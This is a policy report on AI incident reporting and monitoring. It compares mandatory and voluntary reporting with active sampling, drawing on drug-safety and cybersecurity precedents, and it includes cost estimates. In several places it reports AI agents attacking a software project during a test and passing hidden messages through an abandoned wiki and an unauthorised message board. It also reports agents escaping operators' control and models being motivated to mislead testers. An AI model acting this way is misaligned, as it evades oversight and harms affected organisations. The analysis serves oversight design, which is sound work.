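*Evaluation of serious adverse drug reactions*, by Bennett, Nebeker and colleagues, compares RADAR's work on 16 reactions with that of the FDA and manufacturers. RADAR had fewer case reports than the FDA's databases (472 against 2,296), but 92 per cent of its reports included a history and physical examination, compared with 45 per cent of the FDA's. RADAR's safety notices were also more useful to doctors, because 93 per cent of them covered treatment or prevention, compared with 25 per cent of manufacturers' notices.

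However, RADAR's notices appeared four years after a drug's approval, while manufacturers' appeared after two. Gailmard and colleagues cite this study as evidence that RADAR found reactions more quickly than the FDA alone, but its summary reports no such advantage and calls RADAR's notices "less timely". RADAR's investigators were also assessing their own project. *Gathering and Exploring Scientific Knowledge in Pharmacovigilance* criticises the amount of manual labour involved. That much labour makes more sense for a few serious events, such as an AI agent's attack on another company, than for thousands of complaints about bad advice.

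### What active monitoring of AI exists

No government has a Sentinel for AI. Several have pieces of one.

| Form | What an agency can learn | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | How a model behaves in situations that officials choose | The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models |
| Evaluators inside labs | Logs, agents' written reasoning and staff's explanations | By invitation, as with METR's six days at OpenAI |
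| Compelled documents | What a company has already written down | EU information requests and US subpoenas |
| Audits | Whether a company follows its own safety procedures | Part of some laws, with little experience so far |
| Usage data | How many people use a system, for what, and how often it goes wrong | Companies publish figures when they choose to |
| Scanning public sources | Incidents and products that leave a public trace | News monitors and surveys of published software |

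The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest in demanding documents from American developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted material on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so its investigators have most reason to ask whether a company misled or harmed consumers. They might be less interested in a dangerous model if the company had told consumers nothing false about it.

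*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) lists regular audits among the duties in New York's RAISE Act. An audit is active monitoring only if the agency chooses what the auditor examines or can see the results. If the developer chooses what is examined, keeps the results and sends the agency only a certificate, the agency is still just receiving reports.

Governments can also learn from public data without a developer's help. Matias and Zhang link to a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,000 tools for AI agents. They report that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, and that most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. An agency can use figures like these to estimate how many people could be exposed to a hazard before anyone reports harm.

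Looking for weaknesses instead of incidents has worked well in cybersecurity. Gailmard and colleagues report that CISA, the federal cyber agency, has found and helped to fix more than 25 million vulnerabilities on federal networks. Under a pilot that began in 2022, its warnings to more than 7,600 organisations also led to fixes for over 3 million flaws. An AI agency could similarly look for agents with more access than they need, although it would first need a way to recognise them.

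The most informative form of active monitoring would be access to usage data, and developers already have much of what it requires. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen conversations as they happen, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged ones, and periodic reviews of stored logs. As in Sentinel, a regulator could send each developer the same query to run on its logs and ask only for totals in return.

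The insurers that run Sentinel's queries do not make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. An AI developer running such queries would be counting the failures of its own product, so the agency would need some way to check the count. It could, for example, have its own staff run the query on the developer's premises, or add known harmful conversations to the logs and see whether the developer's total includes them.

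Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which leaves no central log for an agency to search. Matias and Zhang point out that the model's developer cannot observe incidents in that case either. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. An agency would have to look for that kind of harm on the networks under attack.

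### Searching the news

The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database come closest to a general count of AI incidents. The OECD's software scans the news and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Sidhu and colleagues report that it accepts submissions from the public and publishes a leaderboard to encourage them.

The OECD includes an event only if it led to harm, while the AI Incident Database accepts "alleged harm or near harm". If somebody stops an AI agent just before it deletes a hospital's records, the event qualifies only for the AI Incident Database.

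Both rely mostly on news coverage, so they have the same gaps. Suppose journalists hear about 20 per cent of incidents, write about a quarter of those, and mention AI's role in 80 per cent of the articles. A perfect search of the news would find 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 4 per cent of incidents. Scanning twice as many outlets barely helps if they all cover the same stories.

The missing 96 per cent would also be skewed towards harms that attract less press coverage. A lawsuit over a teenager's death attracts reporters, but a small-town benefits office that wrongly rejects claims may not.

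News searches are still useful because they are quick, they require nothing from the developer, and no company can refuse to take part. An agency could treat each new story as a reason to ask for records, as it would with a passive report.

### How many conversations would an agency have to read?

Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in every million conversations, and a regulator can examine a random sample. The chance of seeing no dangerous conversation among n is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the regulator needs this to fall to 5 per cent:

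n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million.

The regulator cannot read 3 million conversations, so it uses an automated detector. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, it raises about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three true ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is real. Checking every flag, at five minutes each, would take one person about 250 hours.

That calculation assumes the detector never misses a dangerous conversation. If it catches 80 per cent of them, the sample has to grow to about 3.75 million. A second detector could screen out false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed only 1 per cent of them, about 30 would remain, but two detectors built on similar models will probably make some of the same mistakes.

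Three true cases are enough to prove that the hazard exists, but too few to estimate its rate well. A regulator who found exactly three could say only that the rate was probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per million conversations. Estimating it to within about 10 per cent would take nearly 400 cases, and so nearly 400 million conversations.

A regulator that knows where to look needs a far smaller sample. If the danger arises mainly when people ask about mixing medicines, and one such conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a sample of 30,000 of these conversations is enough, and would produce about three true alarms and 30 false ones. However, the regulator would learn nothing about conversations on other subjects.

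Passive reports can be as useful as sampling for this kind of event. In the earlier example of a chatbot with this rate of harm and 100 million conversations a year, the regulator received 10 reports without reading any conversations, while the sample of 3 million finds only three cases. But the regulator can estimate a rate of harm from the sample because it knows how many conversations it checked, and the sample can include people who never realised that the advice was bad.

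Sampling works better when one incident leaves many traces. The Hugging Face attack involved roughly 700 agents, so a random 1 per cent sample of OpenAI's agents would have included about seven of the attackers. But the sample would have had to cover internal tests as well as customers' use, and somebody would have had to understand what those seven agents were doing.

### Privacy, secrecy and the choice of question

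People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many would object to a government reading any of it. Sentinel's method of leaving records where they are and collecting totals reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging users' data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names or combine records, because attackers may still be able to identify users.

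An agency may also want more than totals. Seitz and Tahir (2026) report in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, wants to collect and examine the health data of millions of Americans, with help from state organisations that let hospitals share records. Kennedy, a vaccine sceptic, is looking for links between vaccines, injuries and autism. Some of the organisations depend on public money, and one Nebraska nonprofit that is cooperating with the project has received millions of federal dollars.

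The project also shows how much depends on who chooses the question. An official who runs 20 independent tests on harmless associations, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false alarm. Davis lists a "political safe harbor" among a monitoring system's needs. A practical safeguard would be to publish the question, the comparison group and the limit on false alarms before anybody runs the query.

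Gailmard and colleagues observe that companies also use trade secrecy to withhold information that regulators may need. Totals reveal little about how a model works, so developers have a weak case for refusing to share them. An investigator looking for a cause needs the logs and system documentation that Ezell and colleagues describe, which companies have better reason to withhold. Sentinel promises not to publish confidential business information without consent unless the law requires it, and an AI agency could offer the same terms.

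The people running the queries need to understand the data. Davis's team found that an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. The health organisations had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years, which made the newer vaccine look worse, and the result reversed once the researchers allowed for this. Likewise, when an AI developer improves its detector, its model will seem to have become more dangerous. Agencies already short of specialists would have to spot such errors across several companies' systems, often with less time than Davis had.

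Even a well-staffed agency mostly finds the harms it thought to look for. From 2016 to 2021 the FDA took up 133 safety concerns in Sentinel and finished assessing 54. Each concern paired a particular product with a particular harm. In some cases Sentinel was not good enough and the FDA had to order a study from the manufacturer, for reasons that included missing clinical detail and the need to look for unspecified harms to pregnant women and their babies. Sentinel's staff are building tools that search many outcomes at once. These tools will need strict limits on false alarms, for the reason the 20 tests show. Few officials would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were passing messages through an abandoned German wiki before someone found the messages by chance.

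Government testing can find behaviour that nobody has reported, but the UK institute's July test ended in an attack on a real software project. Cutting the test off from the internet and giving the model imitation targets could reduce that risk, but the model's good behaviour might not last outside the test. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise that incentive. If an agency decides that a test needs internet access, somebody outside the agency should be able to stop the test, and the agency should have to report its own incidents by the same deadline as a developer.

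## What collecting and handling reports costs

Active monitoring needs money up front, so waiting for reports seems cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a passive scheme may be cheap for both companies and government, since a company pays only when something goes wrong. The most detailed official estimate for a large mandatory scheme supports only part of that argument.

Reporters spend money on noticing events, deciding whether the law covers them and filing reports. The agency spends money on receiving and sorting those reports. An investigation adds to both sides' expenses, since the company's engineers have to answer the agency's questions. Reporting can also lead to harm that no budget includes, because people may get hurt when a warning sits unread among thousands of trivial reports.

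### Ten thousand reports, or a hundred thousand

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a year and each takes 20 minutes to read. Reading them all takes 3,333 hours, or about two staff-years at 1,700 working hours a year. If 1 per cent of the reports each require a 200-hour investigation, the investigations take another 20,000 hours, or about twelve staff-years.

Two hundred hours is a modest allowance for a complicated AI incident. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices, or 144 hours in total at eight hours a day, not counting any work they did elsewhere.

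Now suppose legislators lower the reporting threshold and ten times as many reports arrive. The cost depends on what the extra 90,000 reports contain.

| Reports a year | Staff-years reading | Staff-years investigating | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, of which 1% deserve investigation | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 100,000, and the extra ones are all trivial | 20 | 12 | 31 |
| 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 of the extra ones deserves investigation | 20 | 22 | 42 |
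| 100,000, and the extra ones are as serious as the first | 20 | 118 | 137 |

An agency that can hire more staff may find the extra reading worthwhile. At $86 an hour, reading 90,000 more reports costs about $2.6 million, so the work pays for itself if it helps prevent one $10 million incident a year.

An agency that can't hire has to choose between reading reports and investigating them. If all 14 of its staff read reports, they could get through about 70,000 of the 100,000 but investigate none of them. For every 600 reports they read, they can do one fewer investigation. Banks that report defensively take up investigators' time in this way, and AI developers could do the same.

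### CIRCIA: the official estimate

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 that estimates the cost of the scheme.

CISA expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, including telephone companies, banks and water systems. It forecast 210,525 reports over the first eight years (about 26,000 a year), with a range from 83,760 to 463,850. The range is wide because no comparable scheme existed. CISA assumed that 5 per cent of organisations would file an incident report each year, which gives 15,812 reports a year. But defence contractors, who already have a similar duty, report at a rate of about 0.7 per cent, which would give CISA about 2,300.

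| Cost up to 2033 | CISA's main estimate | Share of industry's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule and related documents | $1,056 million | 73% |
| Keeping data and records | $306 million | 21% |
| Filling in reports | $79 million | 5% |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $4 million | Under 1% |
| **Industry total** | **$1,444 million** | |
| **Government total** | **$1,175 million** | |

CISA's reporting rule is so broad that companies pay even if they never have an incident. Almost three quarters of industry's cost is unrelated to incidents. CISA expected 12.9 million organisations to spend an average of about 17 minutes each finding out that the rule did not apply to them, at a total cost of $432 million, more than five times the cost of filling in every report.

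Few companies have used enough computing to come under California's law on the most capable AI models, and each of them probably knows it is covered. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are more like CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents. Thousands of firms that sell or use hiring software may need a lawyer to tell them whether they have to report, and from when.

Updates would also cost more than first reports. CISA estimated that an incident report would take 3 hours and a supplement, which a company must send when it learns something substantial, 7.5 hours. If an AI developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice filed one first report, three updates and a final report, the paperwork would cost about $2,800 at CISA's hours and its $86 hourly rate, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. CISA's figures exclude the cost of detecting incidents, which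 is likely to be much larger for an AI developer.

### Is it cheap for the government?

CISA planned to spend $115.9 million a year on CIRCIA, or about $4,400 per expected report. That is nearly twelve times what a reporter would spend filling one in.

Reading and investigating reports would account for little of this budget. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, 26,000 reports would take about five staff-years to read and 31 to investigate. Even at $250,000 per staff-year, that would cost about $9 million, or 8 per cent of the budget. The rest has to cover the technology, trend analysis, warnings to other potential victims, help with responding to attacks, a help desk and enforcement.

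CISA used the same government budget for its low, middle and high forecasts. It says it would incur much of the cost however many organisations the rule covered, and that better technology can help it manage large volumes. That may be true of storing and sorting reports, but it is less plausible for investigating incidents, because a scheme with five times as many serious incidents needs more investigators or leaves more incidents uninvestigated.

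Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that a reporting scheme needs continuing funding and staff, and they put the cost of CISA's scheme "in the billions". (CISA's figure for government alone is $1.2 billion, so they may have meant the combined figure of $2.6 billion.) They also recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, which would reduce most of these costs. A passive scheme can be cheap if the agency does little with the reports, but then there seems to be little reason to file them.

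An expensive scheme may still be worth having. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*, a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States over $450 billion in 2024. CIRCIA's combined cost averages about $240 million a year, so the scheme would cover its cost if it prevented about one dollar in every 1,900 of that damage. That depends on whether CISA can turn the reports into useful intelligence, a question the briefing also raises.

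The budget pays for little checking. CISA's estimate assumed 100 requests for information and five subpoenas a year, compared with about 26,000 reports. CISA says it is very uncertain how it would identify organisations that don't report, because it would first have to learn of the incident some other way.

### What industry wants changed

CISA held public meetings on its proposed cyber incident reporting rule in June 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants wanted CISA to stop covering organisations merely because they are large. Several said the definition of an incident would cause over-reporting and give the agency too much low-value information. Under the proposal, a serious enough breach would count even if it hit systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. Earlier written comments on the proposal included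 a similar complaint about low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Companies would save money under a narrower rule, so they have a reason to exaggerate the risk that CISA would receive too many reports. Still, the workload example suggests that their concern is reasonable, at least if CISA's staff does not grow with the number of reports. CISA repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria, though it did not promise to narrow the definition. The request was sensible because "only serious incidents" is hard to write into a rule.

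Another complaint was duplication, since a hospital or a listed company may already have to report the same breach to a different regulator. CIRCIA exempts organisations that send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, if the two agencies have agreed to share it. But the proposed rule named no existing duty that would qualify, and CISA could not estimate the savings. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements.

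Participants also objected to the 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when an organisation "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. Some companies had asked for them to start only after the incident was confirmed, but CISA refused, saying that the preliminary analysis should usually take hours and that technical staff, not executives, should generally make the judgement. An early deadline gets warnings out faster but leads to more mistaken reports and more supplemental reports. CISA would accept "unknown at this time" as an answer to some questions.

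The law does reduce one legal risk of filing. Regulators generally may not use information they obtained solely through a CIRCIA report to punish the company that sent it, and nobody may use the report as evidence in court. The company is still liable for the incident itself, so the protection resembles the narrow safe harbour suggested earlier for AI.

### Four years without a mandatory report

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and for now only federal civilian agencies must report to it. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October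 note from the law firm Wiley, points out that the government has not released the text, so companies can't tell how much CISA has changed the rule.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, budgeted $34.5 million in 2023 for CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law, and requested $97.7 million for 2024, long before reporting under the law began. An AI regulator should expect a similar delay between paying for a reporting system and learning from it, especially if legislators leave officials to define an incident later.

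In November 2026, CISA tried to make voluntary reports easier to sort by introducing a form on which reporters indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary, to describe attackers' behaviour. Mascellino reports that CISA hopes this will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. Each extra question takes the reporter a little longer, but it may save an analyst from working out the answer from a paragraph of free text.

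CISA's capacity matters for AI too, because CISA is one of the three US agencies that accept voluntary reports about AI agents escaping their operators' control. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would give CISA $2.49 billion and 2,865 positions, according to AFCEA, a defence communications association. That would be 867 fewer positions (23 per cent) than in 2026. The same proposal would move more money into CIRCIA, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026). In September CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

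Those totals cover everything CISA does, so they are a poor guide to how many people could work on an AI report. CIRCIA's planned annual budget is more than eleven times the $10 million that the US AI Safety Institute had in 2024.

### Comparing a passive scheme with an active one

Comparing the budgets of a passive and an active scheme in the same field, such as VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink, would be an incomplete test of whether passive schemes are cheaper, because the budgets omit much of the cost. The government's budget does not cover the time doctors and manufacturers spend writing reports to VAERS. Health organisations keep the records that the Datalink uses, and they would keep most of them anyway to treat patients and send bills.

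The two schemes also serve different purposes. VAERS supplied the first warning about RotaShield, but researchers needed medical records to measure the risk. If every serious signal from a passive scheme leads to a study, part of the study's cost should be counted as a cost of the scheme. Likewise, Sentinel's budget does not include what manufacturers spend on studies the FDA orders when Sentinel is insufficient.

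Hours spent per useful finding is a better measure. In the earlier chatbot example, sampling conversations took 250 hours and found three cases, or about 83 hours per case, while the passive scheme received 10 reports of the same hazard. If those 10 arrived among 1,000 reports of all kinds, reading them all would take 33 hours per case. If they arrived among 10,000, it would take 333 hours per case. The two methods take the same time per case when one report in 250 concerns the hazard.

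That comparison leaves out the developer's cost of running the detector, which could be large. It also attributes the whole cost of reading reports to one hazard, although the same reports may reveal others that nobody had thought to build a detector for. So a passive scheme is good value when most of its reports are relevant or when the agency doesn't yet know what it is looking for. An agency that wants to count one known hazard may find sampling cheaper.

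### Which reports should a busy agency handle first?

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), Cebrian and two researchers at the European Commission's research centre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, simulated a supervisor with too many AI risk reports. Each month the supervisor receives on average 25 reports from the public, 12 from organised crowdsourcing exercises and 5 from experts. It has half the capacity needed to handle them all.

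Every report has a cost to handle, a potential damage and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, meaning how easily people could run into the problem or exploit it. The supervisor can rank reports by

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × damage).

A common flaw with an accessibility of 0.8 and a damage of 100 scores ln(1 + 0.8 × 100), or 4.4. An obscure flaw with an accessibility of 0.2 and a damage of 2,000 scores ln(1 + 0.2 × 2,000), or 6.0, so it goes first. The logarithm keeps a few very large numbers from dominating the ranking.

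Cebrian and colleagues ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity. The last column of the table shows average damage divided by average cost.

| Policy | Average damage of reports handled | Average cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
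| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Ranking by priority more than doubled the damage addressed for the same effort. Balancing the types of risk gave up very little of that gain. The drop, from 50 to 47, is smaller than the difference between the first two policies, neither of which depends on how serious a report is, so it may be due to chance.

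Cebrian and colleagues then let each group's incentive to report change with the supervisor's response. The incentive rises if the supervisor handles a larger share of the group's reports than the group expects, and falls if it handles a smaller share. Suppose a group expects the supervisor to handle half its reports, but it handles only 30 per cent. If the group's incentive then falls by 2 per cent a month, it will drop by about a fifth in a year. In the simulation, the incentive to report rose among experts and fell among the public and the crowdsourcing groups. Security and alignment problems declined because the supervisor dealt with them, but complaints about user experience and content moderation came back.

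An AI regulator that concentrates on expert reports may receive fewer and fewer complaints from the public and mistakenly conclude that the public has fewer problems.

The simulation can't show how likely that is, because many of its results follow from its assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues set the scale of damage in expert reports at five times that in public ones, so ranking by damage was bound to favour experts. They also assumed that experts never report privacy, misinformation or bias, and that only the public reports problems with user experience or content moderation, although real experts cover a wider range. The simulated supervisor knows each report's damage and cost in advance, whereas a real official has to read the report to estimate either, and a company may have written it to make a serious incident sound unremarkable.

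They also tested the method on 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. These were conversations, not reports sent to a regulator. Software that detects toxic language supplied both the damage score and the handling cost, so the cases with the highest handling cost were nearly always among the most damaging. A polite conversation containing lethal medical advice would probably have scored low on both.

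A regulator could check its ranking for errors by examining a random sample of low-priority reports more closely. Spending two hours on each of 100 reports would take 200 hours, as long as one investigation in the earlier example. If none is serious, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the rest are. With 10,000 low-priority reports, that could still mean nearly 300 serious ones, so a sample this small would reveal only large errors in the ranking.

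## Combining mandated, voluntary and active sources

Nearly all published designs for AI incident reporting include both mandatory and voluntary reports. They differ on how much reporting should be mandatory, which companies to cover and who should receive the reports. Active monitoring gets much less attention.

### The proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes three streams of reports. Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others under clear guidelines, and a "citizen" channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. A central authority would set minimum requirements for all three, which each agency could adapt to its own field. Dixon and Frase base the proposal partly on healthcare, where they found that voluntary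 reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They also want an independent board to investigate significant incidents.

Gailmard and colleagues would start smaller. They would require developers, who know most about how their systems fail, to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports would cover the rest. Where an agency already runs a suitable system, they would extend it, so reports of failures in AI medical devices would go to the FDA. They cite the FDA's Sentinel as a precedent, which began with narrow criteria and widened them as it matured.

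Wei and Heim divide reporting by purpose. Since a single scheme rarely serves both learning and accountability, they suggest that policymakers may need several systems, each with one goal. For example, companies could share failures in one system, and citizens could send complaints that lead to audits in another. Both would be voluntary, so dividing reports by purpose is different from dividing them into mandatory and voluntary.

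Other proposals would widen the existing mandates. In a brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara proposes adding near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use to what must be reported, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them. Matias and Zhang want the mandates to cover more companies, including those that deploy AI agents built on another company's model.

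Because California is already running a scheme, *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie study by Scott Singer and colleagues, focuses on how to implement it. They ask which companies the law should cover and how officials should triage incident information, and warn that these early choices will shape the state's approach for years. The study discloses that one contributor now works for the California office that receives the reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser works for OpenAI. The contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organizations with a stake in the answers.

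For active monitoring, Gailmard and colleagues suggest partnerships with academic researchers, and Dixon and Frase suggest exploring automated collection of technical data from incidents. Kara's investigations would also be active, but would begin only after someone had found an incident.

### Narrow or broad mandates

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the industry's case for a narrow mandate. The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that broad definitions make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, which it thinks a broad mandate could discourage, because companies would share less if telling a rival about a near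 miss also obliged them to tell a regulator.

The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that the first year led to safety improvements at member firms, but it names none of the improvements, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing achieved. In May 2026 an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what it meant. A voluntary channel would not have helped much, because people don't share a warning they haven't recognised.

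Near misses are the main argument for a broad mandate, because there may be so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

If that ratio held for AI, a mandate would provide warnings even if developers often ignored it. Suppose they report only 5 per cent of their near misses. With 300 near misses per harmful incident, the agency would receive an average of 15 warnings for every such incident. If the events arrive in random order, the chance that the harm comes before any warning is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. With only three near misses per harmful incident, the average falls to 0.15 warnings, and the chance that the harm comes first rises to 87 per cent (1 ÷ 1.15). Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it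 probably differs between an agent that breaks out of a test and a chatbot that gives bad advice.

The extra work might be manageable when few companies have to report. Suppose frontier developers had 20 harmful incidents a year and reported all 6,000 associated near misses. Reading the reports, at 20 minutes each, would take a little over one staff-year. Investigating 1 per cent of them, at 200 hours each, would take about another seven. But the definition of a near miss would have to exclude raw alerts from automated filters, or the agency could receive far more than 6,000 reports.

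Arnold and Llerena sensibly propose limiting the burden of reporting by keeping the first report short. They point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so the threshold for this first report can be low. Legislators could keep narrow thresholds for more demanding disclosures.

The dispute also confuses severity with precision, since a definition can be precise without waiting for anyone to get hurt. For example, in August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), whose members would agree to report incidents to one another. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would report certain near misses and any case in which an AI system accessed another organisation's system without authorisation, whatever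 the agent or its operator intended. This definition is broader than California's rule and easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether the agent deceived anyone or how much the risk of catastrophe rose.

A bill introduced in Congress on 25 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, takes a similar approach (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about incidents such as a model gaining unauthorised access, trying to evade control or resisting shutdown. None of these would have to injure anyone to be reportable.

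Gailmard and colleagues argue for a narrow mandate, but the severe events they would cover first include "emergent malicious behavior" and security breaches, provided there is a clear public or systemic risk. A regulator could reasonably have classed the Hugging Face break-in as either. Gailmard and colleagues may therefore agree with Kara about that case and differ mainly over near misses.

Borrowing a definition from cybersecurity would be simple but would leave out harm caused by an authorised agent, such as one that deletes a customer's files using its own valid password, without breaking into anything. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

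Officials could test the two positions. Since October 2026, developers have been able to report near misses voluntarily to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Suppose an auditor later searches a sample of developers' logs and finds 50 near misses that fit the agencies' definition. If the developers had reported 40 of them, a mandate would add little, but if they had reported five, the Forum's case for relying on voluntary channels would look weak. Experience with a broad mandate could also support narrowing it, for instance if investigators took longer to reach serious incidents and almost no near-miss report led to a repair.

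For now, the evidence favours a broad but precise mandate for the few companies that build the most capable models. Most of the 2026 agent incidents did not clearly meet any legal threshold, and this small group of companies is unlikely to overwhelm an agency with reports of confirmed events. A narrow mandate is easier to justify for the thousands of firms that sell or use high-risk systems, since many would have to pay a lawyer just to learn whether a broad rule covered them.

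### One receiving agency or two

If separate schemes handle learning and accountability, some events will move from one to the other. Say an agent copies files from another company's server and seems to do no damage. The developer describes the episode in confidence to the body that runs the learning scheme. Three months later, it turns out that the files contained medical records, which somebody is using for blackmail. The law can require the developer to file a new report with the regulator once it learns of the harm, so that the learning body doesn't have to break its promise of confidentiality. ASRS, the confidential aviation scheme, likewise gives no protection for accidents and crimes.

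A member of the public shouldn't have to know which agency handles which reports. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, a single point of contact that passes pollution reports to the Environmental Protection Agency and railway accidents to the railroad regulator. Gailmard and colleagues want a similar central intake for AI, which would send reports securely to agencies such as the FDA or CISA. This works well for user complaints, but a company may prefer to report an embarrassing near miss directly to a body that can't fine it.

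It is less clear who that body should be. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes that SAFE be confidential and neutral between vendors. Its participants would run it, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported his own mistake to ASRS, objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public institution without enforcement powers. He would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake without a report, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no such leverage.

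A single agency might do both jobs if it reduced penalties for those who report honestly. In November 2026 the White House's task force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Companies would still have to trust the next administration to keep those limits.

The body that receives a report must be free to pass on what matters. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on it. The EU's AI Act allows authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

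### A short notice, then a full report

The proposals nearly agree on timing. Wei and Heim suggest a prompt first report that the company can amend as it investigates. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice when a longer report would get in the way of stopping the damage. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, and a short notice avoids that problem.

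SAFE has the most detailed timetable. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. SAFE would get a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

California has only half of this arrangement. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to, so the state could be left with only what the company knew on day 15.

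New York's starting point is also open to abuse. Under Governor Hochul's memo on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a slow internal review postpones the deadline. Hoefer uses the false tip to the Philadelphia police to distinguish several periods that a single deadline hides. A report form could ask for the dates of the event, the first internal warning, the company's decision that the event was reportable and its first notice to the victim, so that a regulator could see which step took longest.

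### Logs and usage figures

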